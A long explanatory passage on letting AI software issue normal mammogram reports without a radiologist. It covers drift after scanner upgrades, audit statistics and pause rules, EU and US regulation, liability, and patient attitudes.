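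Few hospitals can do these checks alone. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. The number of examinations looks too low, because at their own rate of 7.6 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding that many cancers would take about 20,000 to 26,000. Their study found 73 cancers in total over eight weeks at two services, so programmes will have to pool their data.

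### Starting in stages, with someone able to stop

The American College of Radiology (2025) describes hospitals that introduce AI in three phases over three to six months. They test it on cases with known answers, then on a limited number of current patients, and then release it to everyone.

That schedule is too fast for automatic reports. A unit the size of Córdoba's clears about 10,500 examinations a year, so three to six months would include only about one to three misses. In a slower start, clinicians could read every cleared examination blind before the result goes out, then a quarter of them, and then a smaller sample. The unit could begin with the scanner model for which it has the most data, and with a lower threshold than it eventually hopes to use.

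One named person should be able to stop the system at any time, without calling a meeting. In a consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to make one person responsible for monitoring and for reporting regularly to the clinical director. A department can safely switch the software off only if its radiologists still have the time and the practice to read the examinations themselves. For a unit like Córdoba's, returning to double reading would add about 1,750 reads a month. At 39 seconds each, the German average for mammograms labelled normal, that is about 19 hours of work.

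### How drift arises

Drift is a change in patients, equipment or software that alters an AI system's accuracy after validation. The clearest documented case comes from the same Aberdeen study. After the researchers recalibrated Mia, they plotted its monthly recall rate and found a sudden rise on four of the service's five X-ray units, at a different time on each. The image headers, which store technical details of each picture, showed that each rise coincided with an upgrade of that unit's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

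| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The AI system had not changed, and the human readers performed about as well as before, but the researchers eventually needed two recall thresholds, 0.27 for the old version of the mammography software and 0.43 for the new one. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) attributes a jump of this kind to a change in sharpness barely visible to the human eye.

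Such changes are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems in 2023 and early 2024. They found seven models, each running two to seven versions of the software that acquires the images. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others up to 150%. One centre had image processing that no other centre used. A threshold validated in one British hospital may therefore not suit another hospital with the same model of scanner.

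Updates to the AI system and changes in who attends can also cause drift. A hospital might open a clinic in a new area or take over another hospital's patients. An increase in women attending for the first time would also matter, since readers have no earlier images of them.

In Aberdeen, the upgrade raised the scores. If the service had been using the software to rule out mammograms, radiologists would have had more to read and would soon have complained. A change that lowered the scores would be much more dangerous, because the software would clear more examinations and the programme might welcome the extra saving.

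### Watching the scores

A hospital can look for drift long before it knows which patients have cancer, because the software scores every examination within minutes. For each scanner, the hospital can compare the share of examinations the software clears and the distribution of scores with those from the silent trial.

A large shift in the share of examinations the software clears shows up quickly. Suppose the software normally clears 76.5% of examinations from one scanner, the rate on the Siemens machines in St Gallen, and an upgrade raises that to 95%, the rate on the Philips machines there. Chance alone would rarely move the share by more than 13 percentage points in a batch of 100 examinations, so a rise of 18.5 points would be noticeable in the first batch. A 5% audit would cover about five of those examinations and almost certainly find no cancer.

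This method can miss changes in accuracy that leave the scores looking normal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara. The two cleared almost equal shares of examinations, but the newer one cleared less than a third as many screen-detected cancers. If a later update had reversed that improvement, the share of cleared examinations would not have shown it. The full distribution of scores did change (the share scoring 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%), but it could not show whether the software had improved.

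Scores also change when the patient population changes. Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, first attendance, family history and previous surgery, and the Philips scores were still about ten points lower, which suggests that the difference came from the machines. Kelly and colleagues found that results varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to recognise. A programme should therefore use the silent trial to learn how much its scores normally vary.

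### Five ways to look for missed cancers

Score monitoring cannot count missed cancers. These methods can find them, or show that the software has become more likely to cause them:

| Method | What it can detect | What it overlooks | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Visible cancers at any score | Cancers the auditors also miss | Weeks for one case, often years for a reliable rate |
| Audit near the threshold | Visible cancers with scores just below it | Cancers with the lowest scores | Somewhat sooner than a random audit |
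| Seeded test cases | Faults and changes in the AI software | New scanners and new patients | The same day |
| Second AI system | Cancers that it scores higher than the first | Weaknesses that both systems share | Minutes, plus time for a clinician to check |
| Cancer registry | Every diagnosed cancer | Whether anyone could have seen it earlier | Two or three years, plus registration |

In a random audit, clinicians read a sample of cleared examinations without seeing the software's result. This is the only way to estimate the miss rate across all low-risk examinations while women with missed findings can still benefit.

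The Norwegian counts suggest that auditing near the threshold, where cancers should be more common, is modestly more efficient than random sampling. In Bergan and colleagues' data, scores of 6 and 7 made up 22% of the low-risk examinations and contained six of the 21 screen-detected cancers (29%). In Larsen and colleagues' data, the same two scores made up less than a third of the examinations and contained 47% of the cancers with the older version and 60% with the newer one. An auditor would therefore find 1.3 to 2 times as many cancers per read as with random sampling. But the older version gave the lowest possible score to five of its 32 cleared cancers, and an audit near the threshold would miss those. A sensible compromise is to sample the higher scores more heavily but include some examinations from every level.

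Seeded test cases are old examinations with known outcomes that staff run through the software at regular intervals. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that used test sets from an external quality scheme to compare two versions of one AI product with human readers. Because the images stay the same, any difference must come from the software. But this test would have missed the Aberdeen problem, because old images do not pass through an upgraded scanner. After a scanner upgrade, a hospital needs new images from that machine.

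A second AI system could check every cleared examination and refer suspicious ones to a clinician. Suppose it flagged 10% of the examinations cleared in Córdoba, and the flagged examinations included half of the 11 cancers. Clinicians would find about one cancer per 360 examinations checked, compared with one per 1,800 with random sampling. Those shares are invented, and the real ones depend on whether the two systems make different mistakes. A scanner change could also mislead both systems.

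Registry linkage matches women who received normal results to any later cancer diagnoses. It is the most complete method, though Kelly and colleagues found gaps in the interval cancers that local services had recorded. Radiologists also need to review the earlier images, because counting every later cancer as a software error would greatly overstate the error rate. In Aberdeen, radiologists reviewed 82 interval cancers and found that three had been clearly visible at screening, 14 were visible in hindsight, and 65 were not visible at all.

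### What an audit can prove

Suppose a unit clears 19,917 examinations, 11 of which show a cancer that standard double reading would find. A 5% audit covers about 996 of them and would be expected to find:

996 × 11 / 19,917 = 0.55 cancers

The chance that the audit finds none of the 11 women with a missed cancer is e^(−0.55), or about 58%, so it will most likely show no missed cancers.

A larger audit gives better evidence. If p is the true miss rate and clinicians find no cancer in n audited examinations, the highest plausible value of p at 95% confidence comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small values of p, this is close to:

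p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A programme needs about 3,000 audited examinations with no misses to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 5,450 to show that it is below 0.055%, the rate in Córdoba. With a 5% audit, a unit of Córdoba's size would take nearly six years to audit 3,000 examinations and more than ten to audit 5,450.

Even then, the unit would probably fail the test, although its true rate is about half the limit. At Córdoba's rate, 3,000 audited examinations would be expected to include 1.7 cancers, and the chance of finding none is only 19%. An audit that allows some misses is fairer but must be much larger. To have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 0.1%, the unit would need to audit about 24,000 examinations, and it would pass with no more than 16 misses.

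The silent trial is the easiest place to collect those 24,000, since clinicians already read everything in it. At Córdoba's clearance rate, the silent trial would need about 38,000 women, more than the whole AITIC trial. Several hospitals could share the work if they used the same software and similar scanners.

All of these figures are optimistic because auditors miss cancers too. Only one of the two standard readers seems to have spotted ten of the 11 cleared cancers in Córdoba, so a single auditor would find about six of the 11. The expected number of cancers found in the 5% audit then falls from 0.55 to 0.30, and the number of clean audits needed rises from 3,000 to about 5,500 and from 5,450 to about 10,000. Two independent auditors would avoid most of this loss.

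An audit also cannot find cancers that are not yet visible. In Bergan and colleagues' data, three-quarters of the low-scoring cancers appeared only after screening. An audit will therefore underestimate a woman's full risk of cancer after an automatic normal report.

A larger audit, in which two readers check 25% of the automatically reported examinations, would still keep three quarters of the saving in reads. It would be expected to find between two and three of the 11 cancers. It would also lead to some unnecessary recalls, about one for every 90 audited examinations if the German rate for blind reading applied.

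### The monitoring that exists

The largest monitoring scheme for imaging AI is probably Assess-AI, a national registry run by the American College of Radiology. Hospitals send it the software's outputs, the radiologists' reports and technical details of each examination, but no images. The registry tracks software versions, measures how often the AI agrees with the final report, and compares each hospital with the others. The College says 2,321 facilities participate in ACR Connect, the platform the registry runs on, though some may not use Assess-AI.

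Hospitals cannot monitor automatic reporting by measuring how often the software agrees with radiologists' reports. The registry accepts only examinations with complete final reports and treats the radiologist's report as the main standard of truth, but an examination that no radiologist has read has no such report. If a hospital submitted the automatic report instead, the software's output would be compared with itself, and the hospital would appear to have perfect accuracy.

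Agreement between radiologists and the software is a doubtful measure even for the retained reads, because it rises both when the software improves and when radiologists defer to it more. The College lists automation bias among the things that affect agreement. It also acknowledges that confirming risk scores may require following patients over time, which current systems cannot easily do. Its plan to connect the registry to patients' electronic records would help.

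Assess-AI could still be useful for automatic reporting if it compared the scores themselves. If a hospital cleared 80% of its mammograms while others with the same software and scanner cleared 65%, it would have reason to investigate. One hospital could also learn from another's data that a scanner upgrade had shifted the scores.

British hospitals have less shared infrastructure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) left monitoring after sale to manufacturers, though it recognised that hospitals would need to do their own. The College has since published step-by-step instructions for hospitals in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). It is largely unknown how well any of this works. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor,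 adapt or retire AI in routine practice.

Money is another obstacle. The American College of Radiology (2026) points out that American providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that small practices may have to rely on the manufacturer's assurances. It made these comments on a proposal to exempt some imaging software from review before sale, and asked that manufacturers of exempt products be required to take part in an independent registry. (The next section covers who has a legal duty to monitor.)

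### When to stop

Very few published studies set numerical limits. For their silent trial, Kelly and colleagues specified that the AI's recall rate should be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. At one of their two services, the AI still exceeded this limit after they reset its threshold, with a recall rate of 10% against the first reader's 4.7%. The limit compares the AI with a first reader, so it cannot cover examinations that nobody reads.

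A unit the size of Córdoba's could use the following rules to decide when to pause automatic reports and return the examinations to clinicians. The numbers are suggestions based on the Spanish and Norwegian results, and nobody has tested them in practice.

| Signal | Pause when | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Examination outside the scope | The software clears one | The correct number is zero |
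| Upgrade of a scanner or the AI | It happens, until staff have checked new scores | The Aberdeen upgrade roughly tripled AI recalls |
| Share cleared on one scanner | The last 500 examinations differ from the silent trial by more than 6.5 percentage points | Three standard errors around 64% |
| Random audit by two blind readers | They find seven cancers in 5,000 examinations | Córdoba's rate predicts 2.8 |
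| Registry linkage | Cancer appears in 40 of 20,000 cleared women before the next screen | Earlier rates predict at most 26 to 29 |

The limit on the cleared share would give a false alarm about once in 370 checks if chance were the only cause of variation. Real variation is larger, so a unit whose silent trial showed wide swings would have to widen the limit. The unit can tolerate some false alarms, because pausing for a month adds about 19 hours of reading, whereas a shift like the difference between the Siemens and Philips machines would add about two missed cancers for every 1,000 cleared examinations.

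The audit limit is a weaker safeguard. At Córdoba's rate, two readers would find seven or more cancers by chance only about 2% of the time. If the true rate doubled, they would find that many about 32% of the time, and if it tripled, about 72%. A lower limit would catch more of these changes but cause more false alarms. Ten units that each audited 5% of their cleared examinations would need about a year to audit 5,000 in total.

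Registry results come too late to serve as a warning, so they are better used to judge whether the threshold was set correctly. The expected 26 to 29 cancers include the 11 that standard reading would have found, some of which might not appear until the next screen.

After any pause, the unit must decide which past examinations to reread. If the scores show a shift within 500 examinations, about 320 cleared mammograms need rereading, which would take two radiologists about three and a half hours each. If the first sign comes from the cancer registry, the unit may have to reread three years of normal results, and some of the women will already have been diagnosed by then.

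## Who may permit automatic reports, and who answers for a miss?

Even with good test results, a hospital can stop reading low-scoring mammograms only if the manufacturer has permission to sell its software for that purpose and the screening programme's rules allow results to go out for mammograms that nobody has read. European law now lets companies sell two products for automatic normal reports, one for chest radiographs and one for mammograms. In the United States, no radiology product appears to have that permission.

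### The European certificates

A medical device needs a CE mark before a company can sell it in the European Union. For riskier devices, the company must first get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check devices. The certificate covers only the use the company has declared, so software with a CE mark for helping radiologists may not replace them. (Transpara, the system in the Córdoba trial, has a CE mark that does not cover rule-out.)

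ChestLink received its CE mark in 2022 for reporting normal chest radiographs on its own. The Verge Today compares it with a product from the British company behold.ai, which said it had gained clearance in 2020 to diagnose normal chest X-rays. But British regulators required a radiologist to evaluate every decision the product made.

Breast screening followed four years later. Vara (2026) announced on 2 September that its software had received a certificate to report screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist. It is a Class IIb certificate, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. The company and The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* describe these conditions:

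- The software may work alone only in organised population screening, which excludes women with symptoms.
- It may report only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal. At least one radiologist must read each of the others.
- A monitoring system called ATMON must watch each site and return it to full radiologist reading if its signals move outside set limits.
- Any rollout must follow national guidelines.

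The words "at least one" could matter as much as the automatic reports. In PRAIM, Vara's software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal. If a double-reading programme cleared that share automatically, it would need 87 reads per 100 women instead of 200 if it kept two readers for the rest, and 43 if it used one. PRAIM had two readers for every mammogram, so it can't show what a programme would miss with only one reader.

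The Next Web points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites as evidence, tested AI-supported double reading, not automatic reporting. It advises programmes to keep the difference in mind, but does not call the certificate unsound. The study is still informative because radiologists read every mammogram that the software had classified as normal, and found cancer in 45 of more than 260,000. But ATMON sets the threshold separately at each site, and Vara's announcement includes no expected miss rate. The company also has not said which notified body assessed the evidence.

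### What a CE mark leaves to each country

Vara may now sell automatic reporting, but no screening programme has to buy it. In a longer post, Vara says programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow" and acknowledges that some guidelines do not yet permit it. England still requires two human readers, and the European Commission's guideline group advises against using only one, even with AI support.

Vara argues that guideline writers had nothing to consider until a certified product existed. This is partly right, since a programme can hardly write rules for software that nobody may sell. But a guideline group also needs to know how many cancers the software will miss in its own population and on its own scanners, which certification doesn't establish.

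### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that a notified body must check. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations, monitor its operation and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

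Hovda and colleagues think the article allows AI to replace at most one of two readers. Vara thinks people can satisfy it by supervising the system as a whole, with ATMON alerting them when something changes. The wording partly supports Vara's reading, because it requires oversight to be "appropriate and proportionate" but doesn't require a person to check every output.

However, Article 14 also says that an overseer must be able to disregard or override an output. Someone who never sees the cleared mammograms can switch the system off but has no chance to overrule a particular normal result. A random audit would let a person correct some results, and a right to ask for a human reading would let women have others checked. Nobody knows yet whether a court would consider these measures enough.

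The duty to warn people about automation bias may also achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law puts most of the responsibility on AI suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. The psychological evidence supports the first criticism, since training did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight-simulator experiment.

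### The postponement to 2028

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to postpone them because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies they needed to apply the Act. According to the law firm CMS, the duties will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, so the later date applies to ChestLink and Vara's software.

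Vara's press release correctly says the Act "will require" continuous human oversight, but its longer post uses the present tense. The Next Web describes the company as "early rather than compliant".

The duties may change again before 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online guide to the amendment, the EU moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime and will put equivalent requirements into machinery law. Medical devices did not get the same treatment, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* called the outcome for them a partial compromise. But the amendment lets the European Commission limit some AI Act requirements where product law already gives the same protection. Device manufacturers could ask the Commission to limit parts of Article 14 in this way.

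EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act will give hospitals duties too. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* says a hospital using high-risk AI will have to inform its staff about human oversight and could face substantial fines if it breaks the rules.

### What American law allows

The FDA sorts most image-reading software into four categories:

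| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks places for the reader to examine |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | Scores a suspicious finding that the reader has selected |
| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks findings and scores them |
| Triage (CADt) | Alerts clinicians to images that may be urgent |

All four assume that a clinician will read the image. The FDA's definition of triage software specifies that the software does not remove cases from a reading queue. Vara uses the phrase "autonomous triage" for software that does remove them, so an American hospital should not assume that a product with triage clearance may rule out any cases.

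Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. None appears to have permission to issue a normal report without a physician. The FDA has no general objection to autonomous diagnosis, since it authorised IDx-DR to read eye photographs in 2018. A company seeking the same authorisation for chest radiographs would probably need a new category and a trial to support it.

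The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 is an additional obstacle to automatic mammogram reports. It requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, and the FDA's rules require that physician's name on the report, which an automatic report would not have. Congress created the requirement for a physician's interpretation, so FDA clearance for the software would not remove it.

### Why the FDA refused to exempt radiology software

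Harrison.ai is the Australian company behind Annalise, the chest radiograph software in the silent trial at five NHS sites. In October 2025 it asked the FDA for a partial exemption from premarket review for all four categories. Most such software reaches the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under the exemption, according to the American College of Radiology, a company with one cleared product could have launched similar ones without a new notification if it monitored them after sale.

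The proposed exemption would not have allowed automatic reports. It would have limited sales to sites that trained their users, and required those users to be qualified to interpret the images without the software. Even so, the FDA refused it on 1 April 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency thought the exemption would be against the public interest and beyond its legal powers.

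One of the FDA's reasons was that a company's success with one product is little evidence that its next will succeed. Carey reports that over several years the agency had put every notification under one product code on hold. The problems each time included weak performance results or flaws in how the company had tested the software, and many of these companies already had clearance for another product. The agency was also concerned about the limits of monitoring after sale, according to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review.

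The reason most relevant to automatic reports concerns who would notice an error. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists can readily detect harmful changes in the software by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the patient's true disease state may not be known until after a wrong output has led to a misdiagnosis. For example, when software flags a screening mammogram, a physician often can't tell whether the flag is right without a biopsy.

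A flagged woman may at least have a biopsy, but doctors don't biopsy women with normal results, so a wrong automatic report could go unnoticed until the next screen or until a lump appears. If the FDA doubts that radiologists can catch errors in images they are looking at, it will presumably want much stronger evidence for software whose normal results no radiologist sees.

### The professional societies and the companies

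American radiologists' organisations have opposed automatic normal reports since at least 2020. That year the chairs of the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote to the FDA after a workshop on AI. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, says that their letter explicitly covered software that identifies normal examinations. The chairs objected that hospitals use many different machines and imaging protocols, and that nobody could ensure that an algorithm would stay accurate. They asked the FDA to wait until hospitals had used AI widely under supervision.

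The letter did support some autonomous software. The chairs suggested that AI could look for emphysema, osteoporosis or fatty liver in scans done for other reasons, and send its findings to the patients' doctors. A mistake would mean missing an extra finding or adding a false one, but a radiologist would still read the scan for its original purpose.

Six years later, part of their case has weakened. Hospitals have used supervised AI on hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and registries and systems such as ATMON are attempts to monitor performance over time. The objection about equipment still holds, since AI recalls in Aberdeen jumped after a scanner upgrade.

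The two organisations responded differently to Harrison.ai's petition. RSNA (2026) opposed it outright. It warned that failures of radiology AI "may be silent", appearing as missed findings or delayed diagnoses, and said that the system for monitoring products after sale was underdeveloped. It also wants the FDA to require predetermined change control plans, now voluntary, in which a manufacturer sets out future updates for approval in advance.

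The American College of Radiology listed conditions for granting the petition rather than asking the FDA to reject it. It insisted on qualified users and described AI as "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment". It also noted that the FDA's existing database of device problems depends on complaints. A radiologist who disagrees with the software usually writes the report without filing a complaint. With automatic reports, there would be no radiologist to disagree, so faults would be even less likely to appear in the database.

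Supporters of wider use argue that caution also harms patients. Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected American shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033, and describes rural hospitals where a chest X-ray taken at night may wait a long time to be read. It estimates that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Vara makes a similar case for Europe, where radiologists read each mammogram twice although about 97% are normal. Both companies have a commercial interest in wider use because they sell diagnostic AI, and the radiologists' organisations also have an interest because they represent the people it might replace.

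The shortage is a good reason to test automatic reporting, but one of Harrison.ai's proposals would weaken the evidence. The company wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone instead of reader studies, in which many readers interpret the same cases, arguing that clinicians routinely verify what AI tells them. The College has also suggested that reader studies might matter less if all users are qualified. But the readers in the Nottingham experiment were qualified, and they still missed more of the unmarked cancers with AI than without it. A test of the software alone would not have shown this. Such a test suits examinations that AI clears without a reader, but those that clinicians still read need a reader study.

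### Who is liable when nobody read the image?

When a radiologist misses a visible cancer, the patient can claim that a competent radiologist would have found it. If the normal report was automatic, no radiologist read the image, so the patient would have to bring a claim against the manufacturer, the hospital or whoever was responsible for supervising the system.

The AI Act has no liability rule, so liability for a miss in Europe depends on national law. A new EU Product Liability Directive will help some patients. According to the International Bar Association, Germany must apply it from 9 December 2026, and companies that provide AI systems will then count as manufacturers. A patient who sues a manufacturer under the directive must prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but not that anyone was careless.

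A missed cancer may not be enough to prove that the software was defective. In Córdoba, about one in 1,800 examinations the software cleared had a cancer that standard reading found. If a manufacturer had stated that rate in advance and the programme had accepted it, the manufacturer could argue that the software had performed as promised. The patient would have a stronger case if the software had missed far more cancers than stated, or had cleared an image it should have rejected.

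The hospital would be easier to sue if it had used the software on women outside the approved scope or ignored a change in the scores after a scanner upgrade. It would need to have kept the score, threshold and software version for each examination, because there would be no radiologist's account of what happened.

Causation could be harder to prove than the error. In the Norwegian data from Bergan and colleagues, human readers had also missed about three-quarters of the cancers in low-scoring mammograms. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a human reader would probably have missed a particular cancer too, and this would be true for most women with cancer and low scores.

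The American Medical Association has a simpler policy, which is that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for their systems' misdiagnoses and carry insurance for it. This seems fair for errors in the software, since the developer knows most about its weaknesses and no doctor had a chance to intervene. It seems less fair when a hospital has chosen a riskier threshold than the developer recommended, so the two should agree by contract who sets the threshold and who pays.

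Liability experiments have studied radiologists who use AI, so they are relevant to clinician sign-off. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had detected the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. A radiologist who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to recall a woman whenever the software flags her mammogram, even if the flag looks wrong, and feels safer agreeing when the software marks it normal.

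Liability may also tempt hospitals to keep requiring a radiologist's sign-off when it does little for patients. A radiologist who signs 100 low-scoring mammograms an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each woman and has already seen the AI's answer, but the hospital can still name that doctor as responsible after a miss. Members of the American College of Radiology have told the College they worry that a change in how the FDA reviews software could affect what courts expect of radiologists, even if liability law stayed the same.

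### What patients accept

Most women seem willing to have AI involved in reading their mammograms if a radiologist is involved too. Surveys by Yfke Ongena's group in the Netherlands and Basak Dogan's group in Texas both found that few women wanted AI to read alone. This matters because women can stop attending screening, and lower attendance could lead to more missed cancers than the software does.

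Women's answers may depend on what they think the alternative is. A woman might prefer a radiologist in principle but accept an automatic normal result if it came the same day and a radiologist's took six weeks. She might also feel differently about software that can only clear her than about software that could tell her she has cancer. A programme should ask the women it screens about the arrangement it plans, including the miss rate and waiting times.

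It is unclear whether programmes in the EU would need each woman's consent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they significantly affect a person. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, and national law can provide others. A lawyer could argue that a normal result does not significantly affect a healthy woman, but that argument is much weaker for a woman whose cancer the software has missed.

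Whatever the law requires, a programme could tell women before the visit that software may issue their result, and let them ask for human readers instead. This would add little work for radiologists. If one in ten of the women whose mammograms Transpara cleared in Córdoba had asked for double reading, radiologists would have done about 4,000 more reads over nearly two years, or 43 hours of work at 39 seconds each.
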